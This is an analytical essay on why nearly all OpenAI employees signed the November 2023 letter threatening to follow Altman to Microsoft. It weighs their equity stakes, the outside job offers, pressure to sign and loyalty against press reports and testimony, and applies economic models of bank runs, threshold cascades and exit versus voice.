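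Competing employers gave them some protection against this. On Monday, a day before Scott's post, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned and would join immediately. He made a separate offer to employees whose US visas might be affected. People at Meta and Nvidia also advertised jobs, though Jones found no other offer as bold as Benioff's. Researchers could therefore expect good offers even if Microsoft's terms were disappointing, but staff in finance or operations had less reason to.

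Scott's word "compensation" was also ambiguous. It could have meant salary alone, or salary plus new equity to replace an employee's unvested units, valued at either the old price or the new one. The table applies several readings to the two employees from the earlier example, a recruit from early 2023 with no vested units and a long-serving employee with only vested units.

| What Microsoft matches | Paid to the recent recruit for lost equity | Paid to the long-serving employee for lost equity |
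|---|---|---|
| Salary only | None | None |
| Salary and unvested units, at the price when granted | $2 million | None |
| Salary and unvested units, at the $86 billion valuation | $5.9 million | None |
| Salary and all units, at the $86 billion valuation | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |

A match limited to unvested units would have fully protected the recruit if Microsoft used the new price, but it would not have protected the long-serving employee, who would still have owned the vested units after resigning. Those units would have been worth little if nearly everyone else had resigned too. Only a promise to buy out all the equity, which Lightcap's estimate seems to assume, would have covered both employees.

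The many recent recruits who signed the letter therefore risked less by leaving than their paper losses suggest, because most of their equity was unvested, and employers commonly replace unvested equity when they hire from a competitor. The employees who could have sold shares in December risked more, because they had the most vested equity and no public assurance that Microsoft would pay for it.

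Even a full match would have changed what employees owned. A Microsoft subsidiary could not have issued claims on OpenAI's profits, so it would have had to pay in cash, Microsoft stock or some new form of equity, probably spread over several years to keep people from leaving. Microsoft stock trades every day, so employees who wanted security might have preferred it to units they could sell only with OpenAI's permission. But Microsoft was one of the largest companies in the world, and its stock was very unlikely to triple in a few months as OpenAI's valuation had. Employees who expected OpenAI to keep growing would have given up most of the gain they expected.

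For most staff, then, the offer worked like an insurance policy with unclear terms. It reduced what they stood to lose by resigning, but they were still likely to be better off if Altman came back and their units survived, unless they distrusted OpenAI's future or needed cash soon. The directors also had to take the offer seriously because, as Toner later testified, it made the threat to leave more believable. Nobody ever used it. Altman agreed to return late on Tuesday, less than a day after Scott's promise became public.

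## The letter and the reasons its signers gave

In their letter of Monday 20 November, the staff threatened to join Microsoft. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the full text, which is under 400 words long. The signers addressed the directors as "you", but the technology journalist Kara Swisher posted a copy that day, so investors, customers and rival employers could read it too.

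### What the letter demanded

The signers called on every director to resign. They also wanted the board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and to appoint two "new lead independent directors". They suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left OpenAI's board earlier that year.

The signers made their threat in two sentences that don't quite agree. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, then that they "will take this step imminently" unless the board met their demands. Signers could use the second sentence to frighten the directors, and those reluctant to leave could still point to the first. The signers set no deadline and gave no notice of resignation, so anyone who signed and stayed at OpenAI whatever happened would have broken no agreement.

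Most press reports left out the letter's "may". The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), for example, described employees as threatening to quit unless the three directors who were holding out resigned. But the letter called for all four remaining directors to resign, including Sutskever, who had signed it.

The deal of 21 November did not fully meet these demands. D'Angelo kept his seat, Hurd did not return, and Brockman came back to the company but not to the board. The staff stayed anyway, so most of them evidently cared more about Altman's return than about replacing every director, or were at least willing to settle for his return.

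The signers' complaints in the letter are about the directors' conduct. They wrote that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, had negotiated in bad faith and had replaced Murati within two days of making her interim chief executive. They also wrote that the directors had told senior managers that the destruction of OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission". The signers did not praise Altman in the letter or claim that he had been honest with the board.

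That last complaint was central to the disagreement. The letter uses the word "mission" four times. Three of those uses pair it with the company or its employees, as if harming one would harm the other. The fourth is in the remark that the signers attributed to the directors, who thought the company could be harmed without harming the mission. OpenAI's own documents supported the directors' view, since every employee had signed an agreement that the mission came first even if they lost their financial stake. The signers nevertheless cited the remark as evidence that the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI.

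The letter does not mention pay, equity or the share sale, and its closest reference to investors is the word "stakeholders". This is weak evidence about the signers' motives. Employees who cared only about the mission could have written much the same letter, but so could employees worried about their units, who had good reason not to mention them. A public demand from people about to sell equity for large sums would have looked selfish, and a nonprofit's directors were more likely to listen to an argument about the mission.

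### Who wrote it

Business Insider, which interviewed current and former employees, reported that long-serving staff with large holdings drafted the letter. This is compatible with Shontell's claim, discussed earlier, that a venture firm helped with the drafting. Neither publication named the people who wrote it, and both accounts seem to rely on a few anonymous sources.

Senior managers or people close to them probably wrote the letter. It gives an inside account of the talks between the directors and the leadership team, including a remark one side made to the other, and few of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees can have been present. The writers must also have finished it quickly, because it mentions both Murati's replacement and the "newly announced" Microsoft subsidiary, neither of which was public until late on Sunday. The phrase "lead independent directors" is corporate governance jargon,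 which fits the story that an investor helped, but OpenAI's own lawyers would also have known it.

If Business Insider was right, the people who proposed the ultimatum had vested units and were among those with the most to gain from the December sale. Hundreds of the colleagues whose signatures they needed probably had no vested units. Money could therefore have mattered much more to the people who started the campaign than to many of those who joined it.

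The drafters' large holdings do not prove that money was their motive. Long-serving staff had also worked with Altman the longest, put the most years into the company and known the most about the negotiations. Senior people usually write letters of this kind, whatever the cause. Seniority, loyalty and equity tended to go together at OpenAI, so it is impossible to tell which of them mattered from who drafted the letter.

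The drafting also affects how much weight the letter's accusations deserve. Most of the more than 700 signers could not have known first-hand whether the directors had negotiated in bad faith or what they had said about destroying the company. They were trusting the account of their managers, who had been pressing for a new board since Sunday.

### How many signed

Staff kept signing throughout Monday, and news reports give totals from different hours. Neowin's early report counted nearly 500 names. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* and Fortune (2023) reported more than 500, and *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600. The total then passed 650 and 700. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023) put it at more than 730, and The Irish Times reported 747 by the end of the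 day.

The reports also give different figures for the size of the company. Fortune's early story compared 500 signatures with a staff of 700, which makes 71 percent. A later Fortune story (2023) used the better figure of 770, which would make 500 signatures only 65 percent. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported "at least 725" signatures on Tuesday, although the count had already been higher on Monday night. The programme was probably using an older figure, and "at least" is consistent with a higher total.

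By the final count, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed the letter. Some of the other 23 may have opposed it, while others may have been on leave, undecided, or unwilling to sign anything in public.

Nobody held a secret ballot or surveyed the staff about their reasons, so this percentage has to serve as evidence for more than it can establish. It does show that hardly anyone at OpenAI was prepared to side openly with the board. The directors also had a serious problem even if many signers were bluffing, because OpenAI would still have lost more than 370 people if only half of them had followed through.

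The percentage can also be used to test one version of the argument about money, that employees signed mainly because they hoped to sell units in December. If that were so, employees with vested units should have signed much more often than recent recruits, who probably had none. At least 370 people had joined since the spring. Even if all 23 non-signers were among them, 347 of the 370 signed, or 94 percent. If all 23 were instead among the 400 or so employees who could have been there in the spring, at least 377 of that group signed, also 94 percent. The two groups therefore signed at nearly the same rate, whoever the non-signers were.

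This result means that the chance to sell in December cannot have done much to separate signers from non-signers. It does not rule out a broader financial motive, because the recruits also held units that would lose value if OpenAI failed. Comparing employees by salary, team or visa status would not reveal much either, because so few of them did not sign.

The percentage is even weaker evidence of how strongly people felt. The letter made several demands, and employees had to accept or refuse them all. Someone who wanted Altman back but had nothing against Toner or McCauley would have signed the same letter as someone who mainly wanted the board gone. Those who signed on Monday afternoon also knew that hundreds of colleagues had already signed, so their signatures were less independent and less risky than the first few dozen.

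### Money and the Microsoft bluff

The most direct evidence of a financial motive comes from Business Insider's interviews, summarised in Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* and DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). One unnamed employee did not think Altman was the best possible chief executive, but said millions of dollars and the staff's equity were at stake.

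This employee was worried about OpenAI's valuation as a whole, not just the December sale. That fits the number of signatures better than concern about the sale alone, because recent recruits also had reason to worry about the valuation.

The remark is believable and does not read like public relations. Admitting to a concern for money rarely makes people or their colleagues look better, and this employee was unenthusiastic about Altman. But it is one person's view, and that person's job, holdings and length of service are unknown. The employee may have been describing the mood in the office as much as admitting a personal motive. The remark shows that at least one employee thought about the money. Others very likely did too, though no interview can show how many.

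Business Insider's sources also cast doubt on the threat to leave. Sohail attributes the word "bluff" to a former employee in one place and to several current and former employees in another, so it isn't clear how many people used it. A current employee, who regarded Microsoft as the slowest of the big technology companies, claimed that nobody wanted to work there. DailyAI also reports that staff considered Microsoft bureaucratic.

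Microsoft's workforce might not have welcomed OpenAI's staff either. The company had laid off more than 10,000 people earlier that year and frozen salaries. According to Sohail, hundreds of Microsoft employees were reportedly furious that the company had promised to match the pay of several hundred OpenAI employees.

Even employees who hoped never to work for Microsoft might have accepted jobs there once most of their colleagues had left and OpenAI's units had become worthless. The letter's phrase "may choose to resign" suited people in this position.

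Business Insider published the interviews in early December, after Altman had returned and the threat had worked. By then, a current employee had good reason to say they had wanted to stay at OpenAI all along. On 20 November, the same person might not have known what they would do. If the former employee had left before the crisis, they were describing other people's intentions.

Employees' reluctance to join Microsoft fits a financial motive, since by moving they would have given up any further growth in the value of their units, but it fits equally well with liking their jobs and colleagues. Sohail's summary includes both the lost equity and the dislike of Microsoft's slowness, without ranking them.

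Immigration status gave some employees another reason for concern. People on work visas generally depend on an employer to remain in the United States, and Benioff's separate offer to visa holders suggests that at least one rival employer thought the worry was real. This worry could have either discouraged or encouraged signing. Threatening to resign was risky for a visa holder, but so was staying at a company that might collapse, and Microsoft had promised everyone a job. The motive is plausible but unconfirmed, since none of the signers' accounts described here gives a visa as the reason.

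### Fear that OpenAI would collapse

Several signers said they signed because OpenAI would not survive without Altman. In a post that The Guardian quoted, a researcher named Noam wrote that the staff were united and that unless Altman and Brockman returned "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". Sutskever later testified at the trial that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026).

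This fear was reasonable after the weekend's resignations and changes of chief executive. But the letter added to the danger its signers wanted to avoid, because each new signature made it more likely that OpenAI would lose most of its staff if the directors didn't give in.

Fear of collapse is also hard to classify as a motive. An employee whose savings were in OpenAI units would fear a collapse, and so would someone who thought OpenAI was the laboratory most likely to develop AI safely. Both could truthfully say that they had signed to save the company. Noam does not say in his post what he most wanted to save, and most public statements from that week are no more specific.

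Rosie Campbell, a former AI safety employee at OpenAI, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in 2026. She said she had signed the letter because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was less committed to safety.

Signing for this reason makes sense, even though the letter threatened a move to Microsoft, if she expected the move to happen anyway unless the board gave in. If most of her colleagues were going to follow Altman, the best way to keep them out of Microsoft was to get him back to OpenAI quickly, and the letter was the means available. An employee with no equity could have signed for the same reason.

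Campbell's testimony is better evidence than most of what the press reported, because she gave her name, spoke under oath and could be cross-examined. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers called her and that her evidence, like that of two other witnesses that day, suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Her account of why she signed did little to help Musk's case, so she is less likely to have shaped it to suit the side that called her.

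Her account still warrants caution because she was recalling a decision from two and a half years earlier. By then she was a critic of the company, and a concern for safety was the most creditable reason she could give for having helped to restore its chief executive. People tend to remember their motives as better than they were, even when they are being honest. She also worked on safety, so an engineer or a salesperson may have had different reasons.

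Her evidence does weaken the claim that anyone who cared about the mission should have backed the directors. A safety researcher might ordinarily have welcomed a board willing to put the mission ahead of the company. By Monday, however, the alternative to Altman's OpenAI was no longer a more careful OpenAI. If the staff left, the board would control very little, and the same researchers would be building the same systems at a company with shareholders and no charitable mission.

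### Loyalty and anger

Staff had begun to support Altman in public before anyone outside knew of Microsoft's plans. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, reported that most employees, including Murati, posted messages supporting him and Brockman on Saturday night, which it called "the night of a hundred hearts". The name is not a count, but a hundred people would have been only 13 percent of the staff, so "most" may be an exaggeration.

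The employees who posted hearts on social media on Saturday did so before any public promise of jobs, though they may have read that the share sale was in trouble. Their posts are good evidence that many of them liked Altman or were unhappy about the firing. But posting a heart was easy and didn't commit anyone to resign, so the posts show little about what employees would have given up for him.

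After the letter became public, many employees posted a new slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which does not mention Altman. Some staff seem to have been loyal mainly to one another, which would explain why people who had joined only months before, and who can hardly have known him well, signed the letter. Business Insider's sources also played down devotion to Altman. In Sohail's summary, the staff did not have a cult-like relationship with him.

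Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, wrote that the company's unity in November was a distant memory by the following May. The later quarrels suggest that the staff's agreement, though it may have been real, covered less than it appeared to, perhaps only that this firing, carried out in this way, had to be undone.

The directors' handling of the firing gave employees plenty of reason to be angry. SemiAnalysis noted that the board had not explained its decision even inside the company. The only explanation staff got came from Lightcap, who talked to the board and then told employees in a memo that the decision "was not made in response to malfeasance" or to anything related to the company's finances, business, safety, or security and privacy practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The New Daily's *Tech world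 in uproar* (2023) carried the memo, citing The New York Times.

Lightcap's memo probably damaged the board badly. Staff who had wondered whether Altman had done something dangerous or illegal now heard from one of the company's most senior people that he had not. The board's remaining complaint was a lack of candour, for which it had given no examples, and employees had to weigh that against the company's future, their jobs and their equity. They did not have access to the memo in which Sutskever had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and some might have decided differently if they had read it.

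By Sunday Lightcap was pressing for a new board, so he was not neutral. But the directors could have contradicted him or given their own reasons before the letter went out, and they did neither. Some employees might also have wondered how a board that could dismiss its chief executive without explanation would treat them.

Anger at the process fits the letter better than the other explanations do, because most of the letter is about the directors' behaviour and competence. This explanation also applies to employees with large holdings, small holdings or none. But the signers were arguing in public and wanted to win, so they would have attacked the directors' most obvious mistake, the lack of evidence, whatever their motives.

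### Pressure to sign and the people who refused

Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Colleagues phoned and messaged people who hesitated. Employees could feel pressure without being threatened. By Monday, Altman was likely either to return to OpenAI or to run the team at Microsoft that most of the staff would join, so employees could expect to work for him again either way. Staff could also see who had signed, and a missing name became more conspicuous as the list grew. Someone with no strong opinion therefore had good reason to sign.

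Leopold Aschenbrenner has said more about his decision than any other non-signer. He belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. In Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, recorded in 2024 after OpenAI had fired him, he said he had not signed the letter "despite pressure to do so". He did not describe the pressure or say who applied it.

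Aschenbrenner refused to sign because the letter "didn't call for an independent board", and he considered an independent board a basic principle of corporate governance. By Monday morning he did think that the directors should probably resign, because they had lost too much of the employees' trust.

The signers did ask for two independent directors, so he was wrong on a literal reading, but his objection has substance. They asked for only two, suggested names, and wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated. If the two men also regained their board seats, the new board would have had two insiders and two outsiders, and the outsiders would have owed their places to a campaign for Altman's return. The letter did not require a majority of directors to be independent of Altman. An employee who thought the old board had failed could still reasonably have refused to endorse this replacement.

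Patel suggested there had been about eight non-signers, and Aschenbrenner replied only that there were "not that many people". Monday's final count implied 23, so more employees may have signed later, or Patel may have been guessing. Aschenbrenner thought the most senior non-signers were Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's first researchers, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever. Both had left OpenAI by the time of the interview.

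Zvi, in *OpenAI #8*, a newsletter that discusses the interview, treated such departures as suspicious and thought it would be telling if a large share of those who refused to sign had left within six months. Aschenbrenner's story gives this some support. He said that before OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, a lawyer for the company asked him whether he and his team were loyal to it and what he had been doing during the board crisis.

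The evidence for retaliation is thin, however. OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking. He disputed that and emphasised a memo criticising the company's security, which he had shared with board members. The letter was a lesser part of his account. He also said that OpenAI had promoted him a few months before firing him, so any harm to his career from refusing to sign was not immediate. People who disagreed with the company's direction in November were also more likely to leave by choice. Sutskever, who signed the letter, had also left by May.

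What happened to the non-signers later also cannot show what their colleagues feared on the day, because employees could guess, without seeing anyone punished, that a returning chief executive might remember who had supported him. The interviews with Business Insider and Aschenbrenner's account make it fairly clear that there was some pressure to sign, but they don't show whether it produced ten of the signatures or several hundred.

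OpenAI's exit terms may also have distorted the record. Patel and Aschenbrenner discussed reports that departing employees had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to access their vested equity. Aschenbrenner thought it quite possible that someone who had signed one could not have given an interview like theirs. Current employees had their jobs and units to protect, and some former employees may have had to choose between their equity and speaking freely. Staff who signed the letter reluctantly or later regretted it were therefore less likely to say so under their own names.

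Aschenbrenner faced a somewhat different choice. OpenAI fired him shortly before the end of his first year, so in November 2023 he was one of the recent recruits with no vested units. He said that the company still offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed an agreement, and that he turned it down because "freedom is priceless". He had the same kind of stake as hundreds of recruits who did sign the November letter, so the prospect of losing equity did not lead everyone to sign. But his willingness to give up that much money to speak freely makes him a poor guide to how much the money mattered to the other 747.

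## Why staff with equity threaten to leave together: a model

Only a few of the 747 signers explained why they signed, and several had reason to slant their accounts. Another approach is to work out what an employee who cared only about money would have done that Monday, then look for ways the staff acted differently.

### When leaving pays

Suppose an employee's units are worth E if OpenAI survives and nothing if so many colleagues leave that it collapses. The employee believes the chance of a collapse is p. Microsoft offers a job at the same salary and replaces a fraction m of the units' value E, but the employee gives up the units by leaving. On average, staying is then worth (1 − p)E and leaving is worth mE, so leaving is worth more when p is greater than 1 − m.

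The table uses $3 million for E, a round figure consistent with Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which described staff equity as worth millions of dollars.

| Fraction Microsoft replaces (m) | Value of leaving | Leaving pays if the chance of collapse is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 100 percent, so never |
| 0.2 | $600,000 | 80 percent |
| 0.8 | $2.4 million | 20 percent |

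An employee who put the chance of a collapse at 50% would value staying at $1.5 million. That is more than Microsoft's $600,000 in the middle row, so this employee would stay, but less than the $2.4 million in the bottom row.

These thresholds don't depend on the size of the stake. Someone with $300,000 in units and someone with $30 million would leave at the same point if Microsoft replaced the same fraction, though the larger holder stands to gain or lose much more. If Altman's return would save the company, it is the best outcome for the employee in the table, who would keep the full $3 million. Taking Microsoft's offer is second best, and staying at a company that collapses is worst.

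In the model, an employee who resigns gives up all their units, but in fact they gave up only the unvested ones. A long-serving employee whose units had all vested would therefore have lost fairly little by resigning alone, but a great deal if everyone resigned.

### The comparison with a bank run

The chance of a collapse depended mainly on how many employees would leave, and each employee was trying to guess how many others would. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) analysed this kind of problem in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* to explain how a healthy bank can fail.

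In a simple version of their model, 100 depositors each put $1 into a bank, which invests the money for two years at a total return of 50 percent. If the bank ends an investment early, it gets back only what it put in. It promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws after one year. If only the 20 people who need cash withdraw then, the other 80 eventually get about $1.46 each, so they were right to wait. If all 100 withdraw after one year, the bank can pay only 90 of them in full. Anyone who expects a rush should therefore join it, even though nothing is wrong with the bank's investments.

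Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that nobody can do better by being the only one to act differently. Diamond and Dybvig thought that the shift in expectations that starts a run "could depend on almost anything".

The staff's choice has the same structure as long as Microsoft replaces some but not all of their equity. Each employee does better by staying if everyone expects their colleagues to stay, because p is then close to zero, and better by leaving if everyone expects a mass departure, because p is then close to one. Economists call this a coordination game. By Monday the staff had seen senior colleagues resign, a third chief executive arrive and Altman accept a job elsewhere, all of which made a mass departure easier to imagine.

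An employee with no idea what the others would do might treat every level of departures, from none to all, as equally likely. Theorists use this assumption to predict the outcome of coordination games. If OpenAI would collapse once half the staff had left, the employee would put the chance of collapse at 50 percent and would do better to leave if Microsoft replaced more than half of their equity. If OpenAI could survive losing 70 percent of its staff, Microsoft would have to replace more than 70 percent of the equity. A given offer would therefore be more attractive the more fragile the company was.

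Microsoft's offer made a run more likely because it protected only employees who left, whereas the deposit insurance that governments use to prevent bank runs protects people who keep their money in the bank. The comparison is imperfect because bank depositors rush to be among the first in the queue, who get paid, while Microsoft had reportedly promised a place for everyone, so OpenAI's staff could wait to see whether the board would give in.

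OpenAI's employees were not in a prisoner's dilemma, although a LessWrong commenter, quailia (2023), called the letter "a classic case of prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. With m at 0.2, an employee who was sure that colleagues would stay would do better to stay and keep $3 million than to leave and get $600,000. Leaving would always be the better choice only if Microsoft replaced at least the whole stake, and a mass departure would then leave nobody worse off.

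The commenter conceded that the textbook version did not quite fit, but the mechanism in the comment is sound. As in a run, the units looked less valuable as more people signed, which made signing more attractive.

Law firms are a real example among workers. Morley's *Why Law Firms Collapse* reviewed 37 collapses of large firms since 1988 and found that many were still profitable when they closed. Typically a senior partner who brought in a lot of business left, sometimes after losing a power struggle, and took colleagues and clients along. The remaining partners were paid a share of the profits, so each departure cut their pay and gave them a reason to follow. Few of the salaried staff left before the end. In the 16 collapses covered by a database of partners' moves, firms lost an average of about 11 percent of their partners in their last six months. The true figure was probably higher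 because the database records moves late.

Morley compares a partner, whose pay comes entirely from profits, with a junior lawyer who gets 20 percent of their pay as a profit-based bonus. OpenAI's staff were in between. A typical package of $300,000 a year in salary and $2 million in units over four years was about 63 percent equity, so staff had more reason than most salaried workers to watch who else was leaving. Unlike law partners, who can take their capital with them, they would have forfeited their unvested units. This should have discouraged them from leaving until Microsoft offered to match their pay.

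### What one signature was worth

The model so far is about leaving, but no signer had to leave. Signing was a way to raise the chance of Altman's return, and its financial value to the signer depends on how much one more name raised that chance.

Suppose one signature raised the chance of reinstatement by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The signature was then worth $3 million × 0.0001, or $300, to an employee who would otherwise lose the full $3 million. If Microsoft would have replaced 80 percent of the loss, the signature was worth $60.

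The figure of 0.01 points per signature is a guess. At that rate, all 747 signatures would have raised the chance by about 7.5 points, which seems low for a letter that threatened the company's existence. If the whole letter raised it by 50 points, an average signature was worth about $2,000. The last few hundred were probably worth much less, because the directors already faced ruin once 500 people had signed.

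A few hundred dollars is a good return for signing a letter, so equity could explain why employees signed if they saw no risk in it, but not if they thought signing might end their careers at OpenAI. An employee could also leave the risk to hundreds of colleagues and, without signing, keep the same $3 million if Altman came back. The $3 million is therefore a good explanation of why employees would have wanted the letter to succeed, but a weak explanation of why each of them signed it.

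That signature was worth much more to the staff as a whole. If their equity was worth $25 billion, as Lightcap estimated, one more name added $2.5 million to its expected value. An executive with $300 million in units gained $30,000 from each colleague they persuaded, and $3 million from a hundred. The largest holders therefore had a strong financial reason to organise the letter and recruit signers, even though most of the people they approached had only a weak one to sign. This fits the report that long-serving staff with large holdings drafted the letter. It also fits the accounts of calls to people who hesitated, though a manager motivated only by devotion to Altman would have made the same calls.

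Most employees probably signed mainly because they had little to lose by signing and more and more to lose by refusing. The board could have dismissed 20 employees if only they had signed, but it could hardly punish someone for joining 600 others.

### How a few signatures can become 700

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled decisions that get easier as more people make them. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. Each new rioter triggers the next until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of one had a threshold of two, the riot would stop at one person, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

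In each period, the share of people who act equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the previous period's level of participation. The process stops when participation no longer changes from one period to the next. Granovetter also modeled a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the spread of thresholds, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passed 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, though the average threshold was still 25.

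So the fact that 97 percent of employees signed the letter is weak evidence of how strongly each of them felt. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A workforce in which a few people were furious and most were mildly sympathetic could have produced that figure, and a slightly different mix might have produced a protest by 50 people.

He also showed how friendships can affect whether someone joins. A person with a threshold of 50 percent would not join when 48 of 100 people had. But if 15 of those 48 were among their 20 friends in the crowd, and friends counted double, the perceived share would be 52.5 percent, so they would join. At OpenAI, a message from a teammate or manager could have had the same effect.

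The number of signatures rose during Monday from nearly 500 to 747, as it would in a cascade. It would also have risen if people had heard about the letter at different times and signed immediately, without checking who else had. Granovetter allowed for such cases, using Max Weber's example of people who open their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. The order in which people signed, matched with their seniority and holdings, would help to distinguish a cascade from independent decisions, but the press reported only running totals.

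People may join a cascade without wanting the outcome. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not particularly want to break the law but would have lost status by admitting it. OpenAI's staff may also have joined in without wanting the outcome. Nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft, though hardly any wanted to work there, according to Business Insider's sources.

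Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called this gap between private and public views preference falsification. He studied revolutions that surprised almost everyone, such as Iran's in 1978–79. Sixteen months before the Shah fell, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Many Iranians who disliked the regime had kept quiet while the opposition looked weak, so support for the regime collapsed quickly once they felt safe enough to speak.

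In Kuran's model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs reputation, which improves as the chosen side gains supporters, and integrity, the discomfort of claiming to believe something one does not. Kuran leaves out any benefit from the final outcome, because one person has almost no influence on it. The $300 calculation is a less extreme version of the same point.

If this describes OpenAI, employees who privately sided with the board would have signed late, as refusing became more damaging to their reputations, and those with the strongest objections would not have signed at all. Aschenbrenner, who refused despite pressure, looks like one of those who objected most strongly. Employees with private doubts about Altman may also have kept them quiet before the firing, when he ran the company.

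Kuran defines a private preference as the choice someone would make in a secret ballot, which OpenAI's staff never held. The complaints that surfaced over the following months could reflect views that people hid in November or formed later. Given the pressure that some employees described, preference falsification probably explains at least a few of the signatures.

### Where staff get their power

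Owners are supposed to control an ordinary company, but at OpenAI the nonprofit's board held that legal power. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps to explain how employees with no vote could challenge the board. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. Voice is more effective when exit is a realistic alternative, and loyal members tend to try voice first. The signers of the November letter combined the two by demanding a new board and threatening to leave if they did not get one.

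A threat to leave is strong only if the organisation needs the people making it. Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, give the example of the advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi. Institutional investors tried to discipline its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, by cutting his pay. He left, and important executives and clients went with him. The investors still owned the agency but had lost a sizeable part of what made it valuable.

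The economists Rajan and Zingales conclude that power in a firm comes from control of whatever is scarce and essential to its work. An owner can defend ownership of a factory in court but cannot own people's skills or working relationships. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), they had argued that a firm can bind workers by controlling their access to critical resources. Someone who has spent years learning to use a resource that only one firm can provide will be reluctant to leave.

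OpenAI's researchers depended on its models and on enormous amounts of computing power. That kind of dependence would usually keep employees from leaving, because a rival could match their pay but not give them the same system to work on. But Microsoft owned the computers and already had rights to the technology, so researchers who moved there could have continued much the same work. This made Microsoft's offer a greater threat to the board than Salesforce's promise to match their pay.

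Rajan and Zingales also describe equity that vests over time as "additional glue". When many people hold equity, they have a stake in the same success, which can reinforce each person's expectation that the others will stay. Rajan and Zingales warn that a firm held together by such expectations is fragile, because a misstep gives competitors an opening just when the firm is weakest. The firing was such a misstep, and Microsoft used the opening within three days.

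Workers with this much power can use it to get more money. Morley reports that as the New York law firm Dewey & LeBoeuf declined, one partner's annual pay rose from $5 million to $8 million, and he demanded a further $60 million to stay. OpenAI's staff did not ask for a raise. This is only slight evidence against simple greed, because saving the value of their units was worth more to most of them than any raise the board could have offered.

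Large workforces rarely agree on how to use their power. Hansmann (1998), in *Employee Ownership Of Firms*, concludes that employee ownership works relatively well when the employees in control have very similar interests, and that other forms of ownership usually work better when they do not. OpenAI's staff had claims on profits but no control, and their interests differed in many ways. A founder with billions of dollars in vested units and a recruit with none would probably have disagreed about when to sell the company or how much new equity to issue. But a collapse would have hurt them both, so their interests were nearly the same when it came to how to prevent one.

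### Without the equity, the sale or the offer

In the model, equity made the staff want to restore OpenAI but also made them reluctant to leave it. Employees on salary alone would have had less reason to want Altman back, since they would have had no units to save, but they would have found it easier to leave. If Microsoft matched their salaries in full, they would have lost nothing financially by moving, even if OpenAI was unlikely to collapse. Fewer of them might have signed the letter, but more of those who did might have meant their threat to leave.

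Removing the pending sale from the model changes much less, as long as the valuation stays at $86 billion. At the spring valuation of $29 billion, units worth $3 million would have been worth about $1 million and a signature would have been worth about $100, but the threshold for leaving would have been the same. The sale may have mattered more because it gave everyone a recent price and a date. Employees usually have only a vague idea of what equity in a private company is worth, but in November they could all see the same price and that it was at risk.

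Whether employees would have carried out the threat depends most on the outside offer. If m is zero, employees never gain by leaving, however likely a collapse seems. They could still have signed, since signing did not oblige them to leave, but the directors would have had good reason to suspect a bluff. In reality, rival offers would have kept m above zero for the best researchers, though perhaps not for many of their colleagues.

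The jump from dozens of resignations on Sunday to more than 700 threats on Monday, after Microsoft's announcement, gives this prediction some support. But threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and the crisis was also getting worse, so the offer cannot explain all of the increase.

The pressure on the board to bring Altman back should have been strongest when Microsoft's offer was good enough to make the employees' threat to leave believable, but still clearly worse for them than OpenAI as it was before the firing. A more generous offer would not necessarily have added pressure. If Microsoft had replaced every dollar of equity, employees who cared only about money would have had no reason to prefer OpenAI to Microsoft.

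### What the model leaves out

If OpenAI had collapsed after a mass departure, its units might still have kept part of their value, because the company would have had its models and some staff. If they had kept 30 percent, an employee with m at 0.2 would never gain by leaving, and one with m at 0.8 would expect to gain only if they put the chance of a collapse above about 29 percent, rather than 20. The model leaves out this remaining value, so it overstates how readily people would have left.

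The model also treats everyone as having the same offer and the same concerns. Suppose an employee would give up $900,000 to keep working with Altman's team wherever it went. With $3 million in units and m at 0.2, this person would leave once the chance of a collapse passed 50 percent, rather than 80 percent. Someone equally loyal with only $300,000 in units would leave however small the chance, while someone with $30 million would stay until it reached 77 percent. Loyalty should therefore have affected the decisions of people with small holdings most.

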